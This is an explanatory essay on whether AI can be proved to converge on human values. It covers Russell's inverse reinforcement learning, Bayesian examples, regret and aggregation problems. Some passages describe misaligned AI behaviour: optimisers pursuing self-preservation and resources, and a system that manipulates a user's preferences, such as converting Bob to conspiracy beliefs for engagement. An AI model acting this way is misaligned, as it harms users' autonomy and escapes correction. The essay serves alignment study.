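# Can AI Systems Be Proved to Converge on Human Values?

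## What Russell proposed, and the terms needed to judge it

Value alignment is the problem of building machines whose objectives match what people want. It arises because a program that optimizes for a goal pursues the one its designers wrote down, which may differ from the one they had in mind. Engineers usually deal with such mismatches by testing a system and correcting what goes wrong. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, has asked for a stronger guarantee, a mathematical proof that a machine will serve human values. In essays, talks and a book between 2014 and 2019, he explained why such a proof might be possible even though nobody can write those values down in full.

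The 2014 statement is a short essay called "Of Myths and Moonshine", a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on the website Edge. Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014) described the fear of machines taking over as a religious story that draws attention away from the devices that can do physical harm, whoever or whatever controls them. Russell answered that the serious worry was machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of a slightly wrong objective, not machines that wake up or turn evil. Such a machine will tend to keep itself running and gather resources, since both help with almost any task. He added that if the outcome depends on n variables and the objective mentions only k of them, the optimiser will often push the others to extreme values. A robot whose objective covers only the coffee and the time taken, for example, will sacrifice any amount of the neighbours' sleep to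 save a second. Russell proposed changing the field's aim from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values".

### The argument of 2015

A year later an interviewer asked him what that phrase meant. It was "deliberately provocative", he replied in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, because it joins two things, proof and human values, that seem incompatible. The rest of his answer takes four sentences and contains a whole argument:

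1. Human values may stay partly mysterious for ever.
2. Behaviour reveals those values to some extent.
3. To that extent, one can prove that a machine will learn most of them, leaving out odds and ends that it doesn't understand or that people dispute among themselves.
4. A machine that has the basics right cannot be very harmful, and one can show this too.

Russell put the last two premises as hopes, saying "you would hope to be able to prove" the third and "you should be able to show" the fourth. The third concerns how many of our values a machine learns, while the fourth concerns whether it learns the basic ones. A machine could learn thousands of everyday preferences and still miss one that matters a great deal. Russell's example in the interview is a domestic robot that has learned a good deal about families but, finding the fridge empty and the children hungry, puts the cat in the oven.

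The fourth premise is also hard to reconcile with the essay from the year before. If optimisers push whatever their objective leaves out to extremes, a small omission can do large damage, so an objective that is "mostly right" is not reassuring by itself. Russell recognised at least part of this difficulty. He told Quanta Magazine that he did not know whether machines that behave well at one level of intelligence would still do so at the next, or whether each step up would require a better account of human values, with fewer gaps.

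### What a robot can learn from a cup of coffee

When Russell was asked where a machine would get its approximation of human values, he described a robot watching its owner get up. The owner crawls out of bed, grinds some brown round things in a noisy machine, does something complicated with steam and milk, and then seems happy. The robot should conclude that coffee is part of what this person values in the morning. This example is enough to introduce most of the technical terms.

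A reward function assigns a number to each state or action to represent formally what a person values. In his essay *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which followed the interview, Russell writes it as R(s, a, s′), the immediate reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a. A cup of coffee before work might earn 1, and the noise of the grinder −0.1. Under the usual assumptions, the value of a whole morning or a whole life is the sum of such rewards, sometimes with later ones discounted. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, such as grinding beans at seven on workdays and staying in bed on Sundays.

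Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the policy that maximises reward. Russell (2019) recounts in *Human Compatible* that he arrived at the idea of IRL in 1997 while working with biologists on how insects move. The team wanted to train a simulated insect but couldn't specify its reward, because nobody knew what a cockroach optimises when it walks.

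The inference itself is easiest to follow with numbers, chosen here for illustration. Suppose the robot considers just two reward functions. Under one, coffee is worth 1 to the owner and tea 0; under the other, the reverse. Before it has seen anything it gives each a probability of one half, and this starting belief is its prior. It also needs a rationality model, the assumption that links what a person values to what the person does, including the mistakes allowed for. Let the model be that the owner picks the better-liked drink nine mornings in ten. Now the owner makes coffee. By Bayes' rule the probability of the coffee function becomes

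(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

and this revised belief is the posterior. A second coffee morning takes it to about 0.988. Every further one multiplies the odds by nine.

This calculation is reliable only if the rationality model is correct. Suppose the owner prefers tea, but the shop has had none for ten days and the robot doesn't know this. After ten cups of coffee, the robot puts the odds that the owner prefers coffee at about 3.5 billion to one. This is misspecification, a mismatch between what a learner assumes and what is true, and more data of the same kind makes the resulting error worse. Even with a correct model, the robot may be unable to distinguish an owner who loves the taste of coffee from one who only needs the caffeine, because both may behave identically every morning. Identifiability is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one reward function,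 or one class of equivalent ones.

### From an approximation to a lasting uncertainty

In the 2015 interview, the machine acquires "some approximation of the values" that people would like it to have. This approximation is a proxy, a learned stand-in for the true values, so the fourth premise has to guarantee that acting on the proxy is safe. By 2017 Russell had a different design. His slides *Provably Beneficial AI* (2017) reduce it to "three simple ideas", which he presented to a general audience that April in a TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*. The ideas are that the machine's only objective is to realise human values as fully as possible, that it is uncertain at the start what those values are, and that its best source of information about them is human behaviour.

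The coffee example shows why Russell changed his proposal. A robot that learns its owner's reward function and adopts it as its own will want coffee for itself, which doesn't help its owner. Russell calls this flaw obvious and easy to fix. In his fix, the robot's objective is always to optimise reward for the human, and what it learns from watching only makes it better at that. His treatment of uncertainty changed more deeply. In 2015 the mysterious remainder was something the machine had failed to learn, whereas in the 2017 design the machine represents it as its own uncertainty. Russell allows that the machine may never become completely certain.

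Representing the uncertainty can change what a robot should do when the robot is able to learn more about what its owner wants. Suppose a robot gives the coffee function a probability of 0.6 and the tea function 0.4. If it must act at once and can learn nothing more, its best choice is coffee, with an expected reward of 0.6. A robot that is sure coffee is worth 0.6 and tea 0.4 would do the same. Russell notes that this equivalence holds in all standard decision problems, and he suspects it is one reason AI researchers neglected uncertainty about objectives for so long. The equivalence fails when the robot can get more evidence. If the uncertain robot can ask its owner which drink to bring, with a penalty of 0.1 for the annoyance, it expects a reward of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and so has good reason to ask. The robot that is sure of the values gains nothing from asking. Russell and his colleagues developed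 this idea into assistance games, in which human and machine share the human's reward function but only the human knows it, and they argued from it that such a machine would let people switch it off.

So the later proposal depends less on how much the machine has learned than on how it handles what it hasn't learned. It also requires the truth to be among the possibilities the machine considers. A robot that gives the tea function a prior of exactly zero will never come to believe it, however much tea its owner drinks, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, which leaves it at zero. Russell's later paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* accounts for this by making the basic result about assistance games, that the robot has non-negative value to humans, conditional on assumptions about the prior.

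*Human Compatible* (2019) also changed the wording of the three principles, replacing human "values" with "preferences". Readers had thought Russell was proposing that someone install a moral code in machines, and had asked whose it would be. He had meant "value" in the technical sense, as a measure of how desirable anything is to a person, "from pizza to paradise". By his test, a person prefers one possible future life to another if they would choose it after watching films of both in full detail. The machine must predict such choices for each person separately, and Russell expects the predictions to be highly uncertain and incomplete.

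### The theorem he hopes for

The chapter of *Human Compatible* called "Provably Beneficial AI" opens with a warning that its title is "an aspiration rather than a promise". It then sketches the kind of theorem Russell would like somebody to prove one day. Suppose a machine has certain components, connected to each other and to the environment in a stated way, with learning algorithms that optimise stated internal rewards, and suppose a few further conditions hold. Then "with very high probability" the machine's behaviour will be "very close in value (for humans)" to the best behaviour possible on any machine with the same computational and physical capabilities. In symbols, if V is the value to humans of what the machine does and V* the best value attainable on equal hardware, the theorem would have the form

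P(V ≥ V* − ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

with both ε and δ very small. Russell puts no figures on them.

Russell compares the machine with the best that equal hardware can manage because truly optimal behaviour is out of reach; he thinks no physical machine can play even Go perfectly in a practical amount of time. He sets the probability below one because learners depend on data, which can mislead them. For example, if a roulette ball lands on zero forty times in a row, a sensible machine will conclude that the table is rigged, and very rarely it will be wrong. Machine learning theorists call guarantees of this kind "probably approximately correct". Russell's undated slides *AI: The Story So Far* adapt the phrase for IRL, as "probably approximately aligned learning", and describe the algorithms and theorems as already in place. The theorem in his book is much more demanding because it has to hold however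 intelligent the components become. For really intelligent machines in the real world, Russell writes, we are "a long way from being able to prove any such theorem".

A proof of this sort needs a specification, a formal statement of what the system must do or avoid. For an air traffic control program, which Russell used as an example in 2015, part of the specification is easy to write: no two aircraft collide. Here the specification contains V, and Russell grants in his first premise that nobody may ever be able to write V out. The proof can still work without a list of human values, because a theorem can hold for every reward function in some large class, including whichever one a person has. Russell describes an early result of this form, in which the human's expected reward is higher with the robot available "regardless of what the human's actual reward function is". This is the best answer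 to the objection that "provably" and "human values" cannot go together. The answer assumes that the person has such a function, and that the proof's other assumptions describe real people. Russell compares the rational human of his models to the perfectly rigid beam of structural engineering, and adds that the human case is probably much worse, since people are not even close to rational.

### Three guarantees that come apart

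To say that a machine "converges on human values" can mean at least three things. Convergence in belief means that the machine's estimate of human values approaches the true ones. In the kitchen example, the posterior settles on the right reward function. Convergence in behaviour means that the machine's average regret, measured by true human values, approaches zero. Regret is the value an agent loses compared with the best policy in a stated class. If the owner wants coffee and the robot serves tea on the first three mornings and coffee ever after, its total regret is 3, and its average regret is 0.1 after thirty mornings and 0.01 after three hundred. Bounded harm is a guarantee that losses, including those during learning, stay below a stated limit.

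An AI system's behaviour can converge even when its beliefs do not. A robot that never finds out whether its owner values coffee twice as much as tea or ten times as much will make coffee in either case and lose nothing. In a small example of Russell's, a robot called Robbie never learns exactly how his owner weighs paperclips against staples, but still produces what he would have produced had he known. Likewise, the formal guarantees that Russell cites for IRL are that the learner gathers enough information to do as well as the person it observes, which may not be enough to recover what that person values. Beliefs can also converge without improving behaviour. A drinks machine might learn its customers' tastes perfectly and use the knowledge to sell them whatever carries the highest margin, in which case its regret, measured by the customers' values, would never shrink.

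The most important distinction for safety is between low average regret and bounded harm. Suppose the robot hasn't yet learned that leaving a coffee pot on the heating plate all day is dangerous, and it burns down the kitchen. The loss equals 10,000 good cups of coffee, and the robot never repeats the mistake. Over a million mornings, or about 2,700 years, the fire adds only 0.01 cups to average regret, and its contribution approaches zero over longer periods. The robot would therefore count as a success under a theorem about long-run behaviour. At the other extreme, a robot that never leaves its box does no harm compared with having no robot, but its regret is a full cup of coffee every day.

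Russell's third premise of 2015, that the machine will "get" most of our values, is about belief, and his fourth, that it cannot be very harmful, is about bounded harm. The theorem he hoped for in 2019 is about behaviour. Whether it would also exclude the kitchen fire depends on whether "very close in value" refers to the total over the machine's working life or to an average over time, which Russell doesn't specify. If it is the total, a disaster larger than ε can happen only with probability δ. If it is the average, the machine can cause one early disaster and still satisfy the theorem.

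The 2017 slides give a more modest "desired theorem", that the human is provably better off with the robot. The result Russell reports in the essay concerns expected reward, so it does not establish bounded harm with the limit set at zero, as the theorem's wording might suggest. Suppose a robot brings its owner a benefit of 1 every morning, with a one in 100,000 chance each morning of causing the 10,000-cup fire. Its expected value is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 a day, so the owner is provably better off with it in expectation, even though it could cause the fire on any morning.

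## Whether human values are definite enough to converge on

Russell's argument starts by conceding that human values may remain partly mysterious. This could mean that values are definite but hard to put into words, that people don't yet know their own values, or that values contradict one another, change over time, or differ from person to person. Convergence in belief and convergence in behaviour both presuppose a true reward function to measure the machine against. A proof may still be possible if that function exists and is merely hard to find, but if it doesn't exist, the machine has nothing to converge on.

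### Values that people cannot state, or have not discovered

Russell is least troubled by values that are hard to state. In an assistance game the human knows the reward function, but Russell explains that "knowing" here means only acting as if one knew it, so the human may not be able to program it into the robot. Similarly, English speakers can hear the difference between "cat" and "cut" without being able to write down the acoustic rule that separates them. People don't have to tell the machine what they value as long as their choices reflect it, so the difficulty of stating values doesn't invalidate a convergence proof.

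The class of reward functions that a theorem covers still has to contain the right one. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that the usual kind of reward function, which adds up a number for each state and action, can't easily express the value of keeping a promise. Giving Maria fifty euros is worth more if someone promised them to her last week, but the present state may not record the promise. A utility function over whole histories can take the promise into account, but many such functions can fit the same behaviour. Suppose a learner watches a person buy ten apples and then two oranges. The person may like apples better, or may assign a utility of one to exactly that sequence of purchases. A class wide enough to include every human value may therefore be too wide for behaviour to narrow down.

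Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, raised a related worry in December 2022 in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* She argued that ethical ideas depend on context far more than anything IRL had mastered. People want an assistant to be truthful, but also to protect privacy, avoid insults and sometimes withhold the truth to keep somebody safe. This makes the function complicated, but people may still judge each of these cases quite firmly, so it doesn't show that no function exists. Mitchell also doubted that machines had the humanlike concepts they would need. That claim is about what machines can do, and it is weaker now, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues noted two years later that language models often use evaluative words in the right contexts. Her most general objection is that human intelligence may be inseparable from goals, selfhood and culture, in which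 case researchers cannot yet define the alignment problem.

The problem is harder when people don't know their own values. Suppose a woman who has never lived away from home is offered a job abroad and can't say whether she would like it. Russell's test, in which she watches films of both possible lives and picks one, assumes that she would reach a definite answer. If she would, the proof survives in a weaker form. Her behaviour today contains little evidence about that answer, so the machine may have to wait until she finds out for herself. Until then, she doesn't act as if she knew her reward function.

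Russell replies that the machine never needs to be certain. In an undated contribution to Edge, he proposed giving it very broad priors over what human values might be and making it averse to risk. It would then talk with people at length and explore their literature and history before taking any serious action. This is a sensible way to handle ignorance, but it assumes the conversation has an answer to uncover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on psychological research to argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values rather than simply looking them up. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that interaction itself helps to construct them. Suppose that one fair and well-informed conversation would lead the woman to take the job, and another, just as fair, would lead her to turn it down. A machine that gave each answer a probability of one half would not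 be missing some fact about her. The machine's beliefs about preferences like this have nothing to converge on, although one could still prove things about how it conducts the conversation.

### Choices that no single number can rank

A person may also know her values well and still be unable to measure them all on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good. They call this a preferential gap.

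Her lack of preference is different from a tie. Let D be the democracy and S the secure country, and suppose that a reward function represents her lack of preference by giving them equal values, U(D) = U(S). Now add €500 a year to her income in the secure country and call this option S+. She certainly prefers S+ to S, so U(S+) > U(S) = U(D), which implies that she should choose S+ over D. Most people in her position would be as torn as before. But if she is still torn, U(D) must also equal U(S+), which contradicts the inequality, so no assignment of single numbers to the options can represent her preferences.

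Uncertainty about the reward function doesn't help here. A robot can spread its probability over millions of reward functions, but each of them ranks the three options, so the robot assigns zero prior probability to the truth, which is that the woman's preferences are incomplete. This is the same mistake the kitchen robot made when it ruled out tea. When the woman hesitates, the robot will treat her hesitation as noise or keep asking a question she can't answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite empirical work that found incomplete preferences in real people.

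One can repair the theorem by giving each option a list of numbers instead of a single number, say freedom 9 and money 2 for D, freedom 1 and money 7 for S, and freedom 1 and money 7.5 for S+. One option counts as better only if it is at least as good on every item and better on one. S+ then beats S, and neither beats D. A machine could provably converge on this partial ranking and never choose something that the person considers worse in every respect. This guarantee is weaker because it doesn't determine what to choose in the emigration case, or in any other case that people find hard for the same reason.

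Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling what people do in such cases as a three-stage process in which a person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as beauty or helpfulness, weighs those standards against each other as far as the context allows, and then decides. A machine that learned this process could show which trade-offs a person has made and which she hasn't, but it couldn't settle the ones she hasn't made.

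A contradiction in someone's preferences is more damaging than a gap. If someone prefers a beach holiday to a city, a city to the mountains, and the mountains to the beach, no assignment of numbers to the three options fits those preferences. The contradiction may be a slip that hides consistent preferences, and the machine then has to infer values from irrational behaviour. But Russell's slides also list the "two selves" described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, one that lives through an experience and one that remembers it, and a conflict between them is hard to call a slip. Someone may hate every hour of a trek and then treasure it for years. Both judgments are sincere, and more data about her won't show which is correct. A proof that assumes a single reward function fails for her until someone adds a rule for combining the two judgments, which the proof can't supply.

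### Values that change, and machines that change them

Change in a person's values is, by itself, mostly a technical difficulty. The kitchen robot, for example, assumes that its owner picks the better-liked drink nine mornings in ten. If the owner switches permanently to tea after a hundred mornings of coffee, each tea morning divides the robot's odds on coffee by nine, so it needs a hundred tea mornings just to return to even odds. A robot that allowed for changes of taste would catch up within days. Its estimate would never converge permanently, but one could try to prove that it follows the owner's current taste with only a short delay, which would be a weaker guarantee.

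But people's preferences change, and following the newest ones isn't always right. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who for health reasons tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and help her order fast food. Russell co-wrote the paper, which contains the most serious challenge to his earlier hopes.

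The paper extends the standard model of decision-making by adding the person's cognitive state, θ, which stands for everything that affects how they evaluate events. Each θ has its own reward function, and the machine's actions can change the person's θ. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under the reward functions of all the states the person could reach. In their main example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob now wants never to see them, but if he became a believer he would always want to see them. In each state he wants that preference followed even if his beliefs later change, so asking him what he would want for his other self doesn't resolve the conflict.

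Suppose the machine maximises reward as Bob experiences it at each moment. The first exposure turns him into a believer and scores −100, because the old Bob hates it. Every later exposure scores +100, because the new Bob enjoys it. The total is positive from the third step onwards, so the machine's optimal policy is to convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for people with two possible reward functions and an irreversible switch between them. If the average reward available after the switch is higher than any available without it, a machine that plans far enough ahead will always bring the switch about. Planning over a shorter period doesn't solve the problem, because clickbait earns reward immediately and loses people's trust only later.

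They then compare eight ways of deciding which version of the person counts:

| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It pays to shift them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Earlier selves have no say, so the incentive to influence is stronger still |
| The person at the start | Their first preferences get locked in, and influence can still be optimal |
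| The person they would have become without the machine | The machine can't help them improve on that course, and can still influence them badly |
| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often only inaction remains |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One version chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can lead the person away from it |
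| Every version they could reach, compared with doing nothing | Often only inaction satisfies them all |

The third row bears on Russell's earlier argument, in his essay on provably beneficial AI, that a robot which must maximise the human's original reward function gains nothing by altering the human. Carroll and colleagues show that this isn't generally true. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him until he becomes one. He then finds that he can't stand the life, but the assistant keeps him at it because it counts only his original preferences.

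The paper assumes that the machine knows every reward function and exactly how each action changes it. Its beliefs have therefore fully converged from the start, yet the best behaviour is still undefined. The mathematics alone can't settle the question, because, as Carroll and colleagues note, a different story about the same numbers can make the influence look welcome. Bob might be a reluctant pupil whom a tutor turns into a lover of books. Where a situation is normatively ambiguous, no theorem can identify "the best policy for this person". A theorem can still identify the best policy under a stated rule for weighing the person's possible selves, but choosing that rule is a moral decision.

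The examples are deliberately small, and they prove that each rule fails in some case but not how often. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends through changes of mind without a theory of whether the earlier or later self has authority.

Gerrit Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, extends the point to whole societies in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026). He uses the term "performative target shift" for cases in which an AI system's actions alter the preferences and values by which people will later judge it. Widespread contact with AI, for example, might gradually make people more willing to let machines act on their own. This is a problem for the idea of convergence, because a machine can get closer to human values by changing them. A kitchen robot that stocks only coffee until its tea-drinking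 owner gets used to it will finish with a perfect estimate of the owner's tastes and no regret, as measured by those tastes. *Constructive Alignment* raises the same objection to any definition of alignment as satisfying expressed preferences, since that definition can't separate a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want. Großmann's example of shifting norms is a conjecture, and he doesn't measure how large such shifts are, but the logical point doesn't depend on their size. A convergence theorem must either specify which date's values it refers to or limit how far the machine may change them.

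### Many people and one machine

Differences between people's values don't undermine a proof as long as each person's machine affects only that person. Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, wrote that no conception of the good life suits all times and peoples, and Russell replied that nobody he knew in the field thought otherwise. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels reports Russell's example of a machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. It would follow supposed communitarian values when an action affects only Chinese people and supposed individualist ones when it affects only Americans. An action that affects both groups requires trade-offs, whether an AI system makes the choice or "the UN, the Berggruen Institute, Microsoft, or God" does.

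This is a fair answer to the charge that he wants to impose one set of values, but for a proof the trade-offs are the difficult part. Suppose that three housemates share a robot that has time for one job on Sunday:

- Ann prefers the garden to the roof and the roof to the cellar.
- Ben prefers the roof to the cellar and the cellar to the garden.
- Cal prefers the cellar to the garden and the garden to the roof.

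The robot knows all this exactly. Ann and Cal prefer the garden to the roof, Ann and Ben prefer the roof to the cellar, and Ben and Cal prefer the cellar to the garden, so each vote is two to one. Each housemate's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a cycle. A reward function for the household would need R(garden) > R(roof) > R(cellar) > R(garden), which is impossible. The robot's beliefs about the three people have converged, but there is still no job that a majority prefers to both of the others.

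One response is to give up ranking the options. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that treat alignment as a contest between policies and look for one that no rival beats more than half the time. For the housemates, this policy is a lottery that gives each job a one-third chance. Against a rival that always picks the garden, the lottery gets half the vote when it also picks the garden, a third when it picks the roof, and two thirds when it picks the cellar. Its average share is (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3 = 1/2, and the average is the same against a rival that always picks either of the other jobs. So there is something definite to converge on, and researchers have proved that some algorithms converge on policies of this type. But this guarantees only that a majority won't systematically favour another policy. It ignores how much anyone cares,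 so two people's mild preference outweighs the third's desperate need.

Adding up utilities does take account of it. Let each housemate's favourite job be worth 1 and the least favourite 0. Ann and Ben put their second choice at 0.5, but Cal puts the garden at 0.9. The garden then scores 1 + 0 + 0.9 = 1.9, against 1.5 each for the roof and the cellar, and the circle is gone. But this result depends on treating one unit of Ann's utility as equal to one unit of Ben's. If we triple all Ben's numbers, the roof wins with 3.5. Ben's choices would not reveal the change, because the tripled numbers rank his options, and any gambles on them, as before. Even unlimited data on how each person chooses for himself can't show how one person's units compare with another's. Russell acknowledges one consequence in his slides by listing the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gets so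 much more out of everything than others do that maximizing the sum would mean giving it everything.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known justification for the weighted sum. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. As Russell states Harsanyi's result in his slides, if everyone has the same beliefs about the future, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a linear combination of their utilities, which for two people is w₁U₁ + w₂U₂. The weights are negotiable. Once somebody has set them, the group has a single reward function, and a convergence theorem could apply to it.

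People don't have the same beliefs, however, and *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that fixed weights then stop working. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose Ann and Ben share one free hour of the robot's time tomorrow. The whole hour is worth 1 to either of them, and half an hour is worth 0.6, because the most urgent chores come first. With equal weights, the robot will split the hour, and each gets 0.6. But suppose Ann is 90% sure it will rain tomorrow and Ben is 90% sure it will stay dry. If the robot promises the whole hour to Ann if it rains and to Ben otherwise, each of them expects 0.9. Both prefer this to the split, but no robot with fixed weights would do it, because the weather doesn't change what an hour is worth to either of them.

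Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal policy must instead judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, and multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the machine then observes. If it rains, the equal weights of 0.5 become 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1, a ratio of nine to one, and Ann gets her hour. In one line on his slides, Russell summarizes a later paper he wrote with Critch and Nishant Desai (2018) as making the weights proportional to "whose predictions turn out to be correct".

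After three rainy days, if neither changes their forecast, the ratio is 729 to one, and Ben has almost no say because he is bad at predicting the weather. He agreed to the arrangement only because he expected to win. Critch's theorem also assumes that the two have learned each other's views and still disagree. A convergence proof is still possible under the theorem, but it must state the starting weights and everyone's beliefs as well as their values.

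Großmann cites two further results about aggregation. Peter Eckersley (2018) used impossibility results about social choice, the problem of reaching one judgement on behalf of many people, to argue that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable demand on it. The housemates' vote is a simple example, since no ranking of the jobs can follow the majority on every pair. Ge and colleagues (2024) found that standard methods for turning many people's preferences into one reward function can violate basic axioms, the minimal conditions one would expect any sensible method to meet. These results leave open a proof that a machine maximises some particular objective, but they rule out an objective with every desirable property, so whoever writes the theorem has to decide which property to give up.

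Russell makes some of these decisions himself. He would give no weight to preferences such as sadism or envy, and he told Gardels that a person's right to life outweighs someone else's religious duty to kill him "every time". Most people will agree, but a plain sum of utilities would favor the killing if enough believers wanted it strongly enough. Russell's exclusions come from moral principles that he places above the preferences.

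### When doing nothing is also a choice

In the 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, Russell called differences in values "an intrinsic problem". He said a simpler remedy could be for machines to err on the side of doing nothing where values conflict, but added that this "might be difficult".

It is difficult for a machine to converge on human values when people's values conflict. Suppose a machine controls the gates of a dam during a storm. Opening the north gate will flood a village's ancient burial ground, and opening the south gate will flood farmland. If both stay shut, the water will come over the top by morning and destroy both. The villagers would rather lose the farmland, and the farmers would rather lose the graves. Because their values conflict, the machine does nothing, and both groups get the outcome they like least.

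The last rule in the table by Carroll and colleagues handles this case better. It permits any policy that every party considers at least as good as inaction, or in symbols

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the expected utility according to θ, and π_noop is the policy of never acting. Carroll and colleagues wrote it for the different selves of one person, and it works equally well if each θ is a different person. Both gates pass the test. The rule doesn't choose between them, but it does exclude the disaster, which makes it a promising form for a guarantee of bounded harm.

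If the overflow would instead destroy only the farmland and not the graves, the villagers would be content with inaction. Opening the north gate would be worse for them than doing nothing, and opening the south gate would not save the farmers' fields. If the overflow would also flood the farmers' houses, opening the south gate would save the houses but not the fields, and the rule would allow it. But if only the north gate still works, the rule forbids opening it and the houses flood, because measuring every option against inaction gives a veto to anyone who is content with inaction.

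Russell argues in his slides that leaving things alone is usually good. The world is roughly the result of people acting on their preferences, so its present state probably suits them, and a robot that disturbs it will probably make things worse. This is a good reason for a domestic robot not to rearrange the furniture, but it doesn't apply to rising water in a storm, which isn't the result of people's preferences. The remedy therefore protects people best in ordinary circumstances, where the present state of the world reflects what they want.

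### Fair principles instead of preferences

Every way of combining preferences depends on a moral judgement, so some philosophers would make such judgements the target of alignment. Großmann describes the main proposal for doing this. In 2020 Iason Gabriel distinguished between aligning AI with people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, which can all differ. In 2025 Gabriel and Geoff Keeling accepted that people's values will continue to conflict and proposed aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process. For example, two people who disagree about burial grounds may still agree on how the valley should decide which gate to open.

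Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a similar position from their criticism of preferences. They would align each AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and have everyone with a stake in the matter negotiate these standards. Different systems would follow different standards, so no single machine would have to add up the preferences of humanity. This would also make a proof easier, because a negotiated standard exists before the machine starts work, perhaps as a written constitution, and doesn't change whenever a person's tastes do. But the theorem would then be about compliance with a standard rather than convergence on human values, and a machine could comply perfectly with a bad standard and do harm.

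Großmann finds a fair process more plausible than a single correct system of values, but he objects that the proposal moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. The housemates' case shows that this is a real difficulty. Suppose they choose Sunday's job by two majority votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option in the second. If the first vote is garden against roof, the garden wins but then loses to the cellar. If it is roof against cellar, the roof wins but then loses to the garden. If it is cellar against garden, the cellar wins but then loses to the roof. Whoever sets the order therefore decides the result, even though every vote is free and equal.

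Moving the problem can still be worthwhile. The housemates can see the order of voting, argue about it and change it next week, whereas they would find it hard to inspect the relative weight a learned reward function gives to Ben's happiness. But a rule for setting the order needs a justification, and Ann, Ben and Cal may disagree about that too.

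## What rational choices reveal about values

Suppose that none of these difficulties arises. A person has one complete, unchanging reward function and either always acts to maximise it or departs from the best action only through random error of a known kind. A machine knows how the person's world works and can watch the person for ever. Russell's second premise, that behaviour reveals values to some extent, is most likely to hold under these assumptions, and mathematicians can say fairly exactly what that extent is.

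### One policy, many reward functions

The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each step the person is in some state and picks an action, which fixes the probabilities of the next state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a cup of coffee one step from now is worth nine tenths as much as one now.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell took the environment and an optimal policy as given, and asked which reward functions would make that policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the answer. A reward function R fits an observed policy π exactly when

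(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix, and P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy π and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state to someone who keeps following π. The condition therefore means that the person's choice in each state leads to prospects at least as good as those of any alternative.

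A reward function that is zero everywhere always meets this condition, because the left side is then zero. Someone who values nothing has no reason to prefer one action to another, so anything they do is optimal. Watching a person in more environments therefore can't rule out the zero function, so Amin and Singh require a learner to get the reward function right only if the person's true one isn't constant.

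They also set aside differences of scale. Someone whose rewards for four states are 1, 2, 3 and 4 will behave the same way in every possible environment as someone whose rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. As with Ben's tripled numbers, the difference matters only when a machine has to compare people.

A more serious problem remains when different preferences produce the same behaviour. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value a second square, y, which lies on one of the shortest paths and which it collects on its way. These preferences would produce different behaviour in another maze, but an observer can't tell them apart in this one.

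### Potential-based shaping

One recipe turns any reward function into endless others that fit the same behaviour. Assign each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for every move from s to s′ the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a person's morning has three states: bed, kitchen and desk. Each day they either walk down a cold corridor to the kitchen for coffee before going to the desk, or go straight to the desk and save some time. Nothing that happens after they reach the desk counts. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potential is 2 for the kitchen and 0 for the other two states.

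| Move | True reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed to kitchen, by the cold corridor | −0.1 | 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Kitchen to desk, with coffee | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | −1 |
| Bed straight to desk | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

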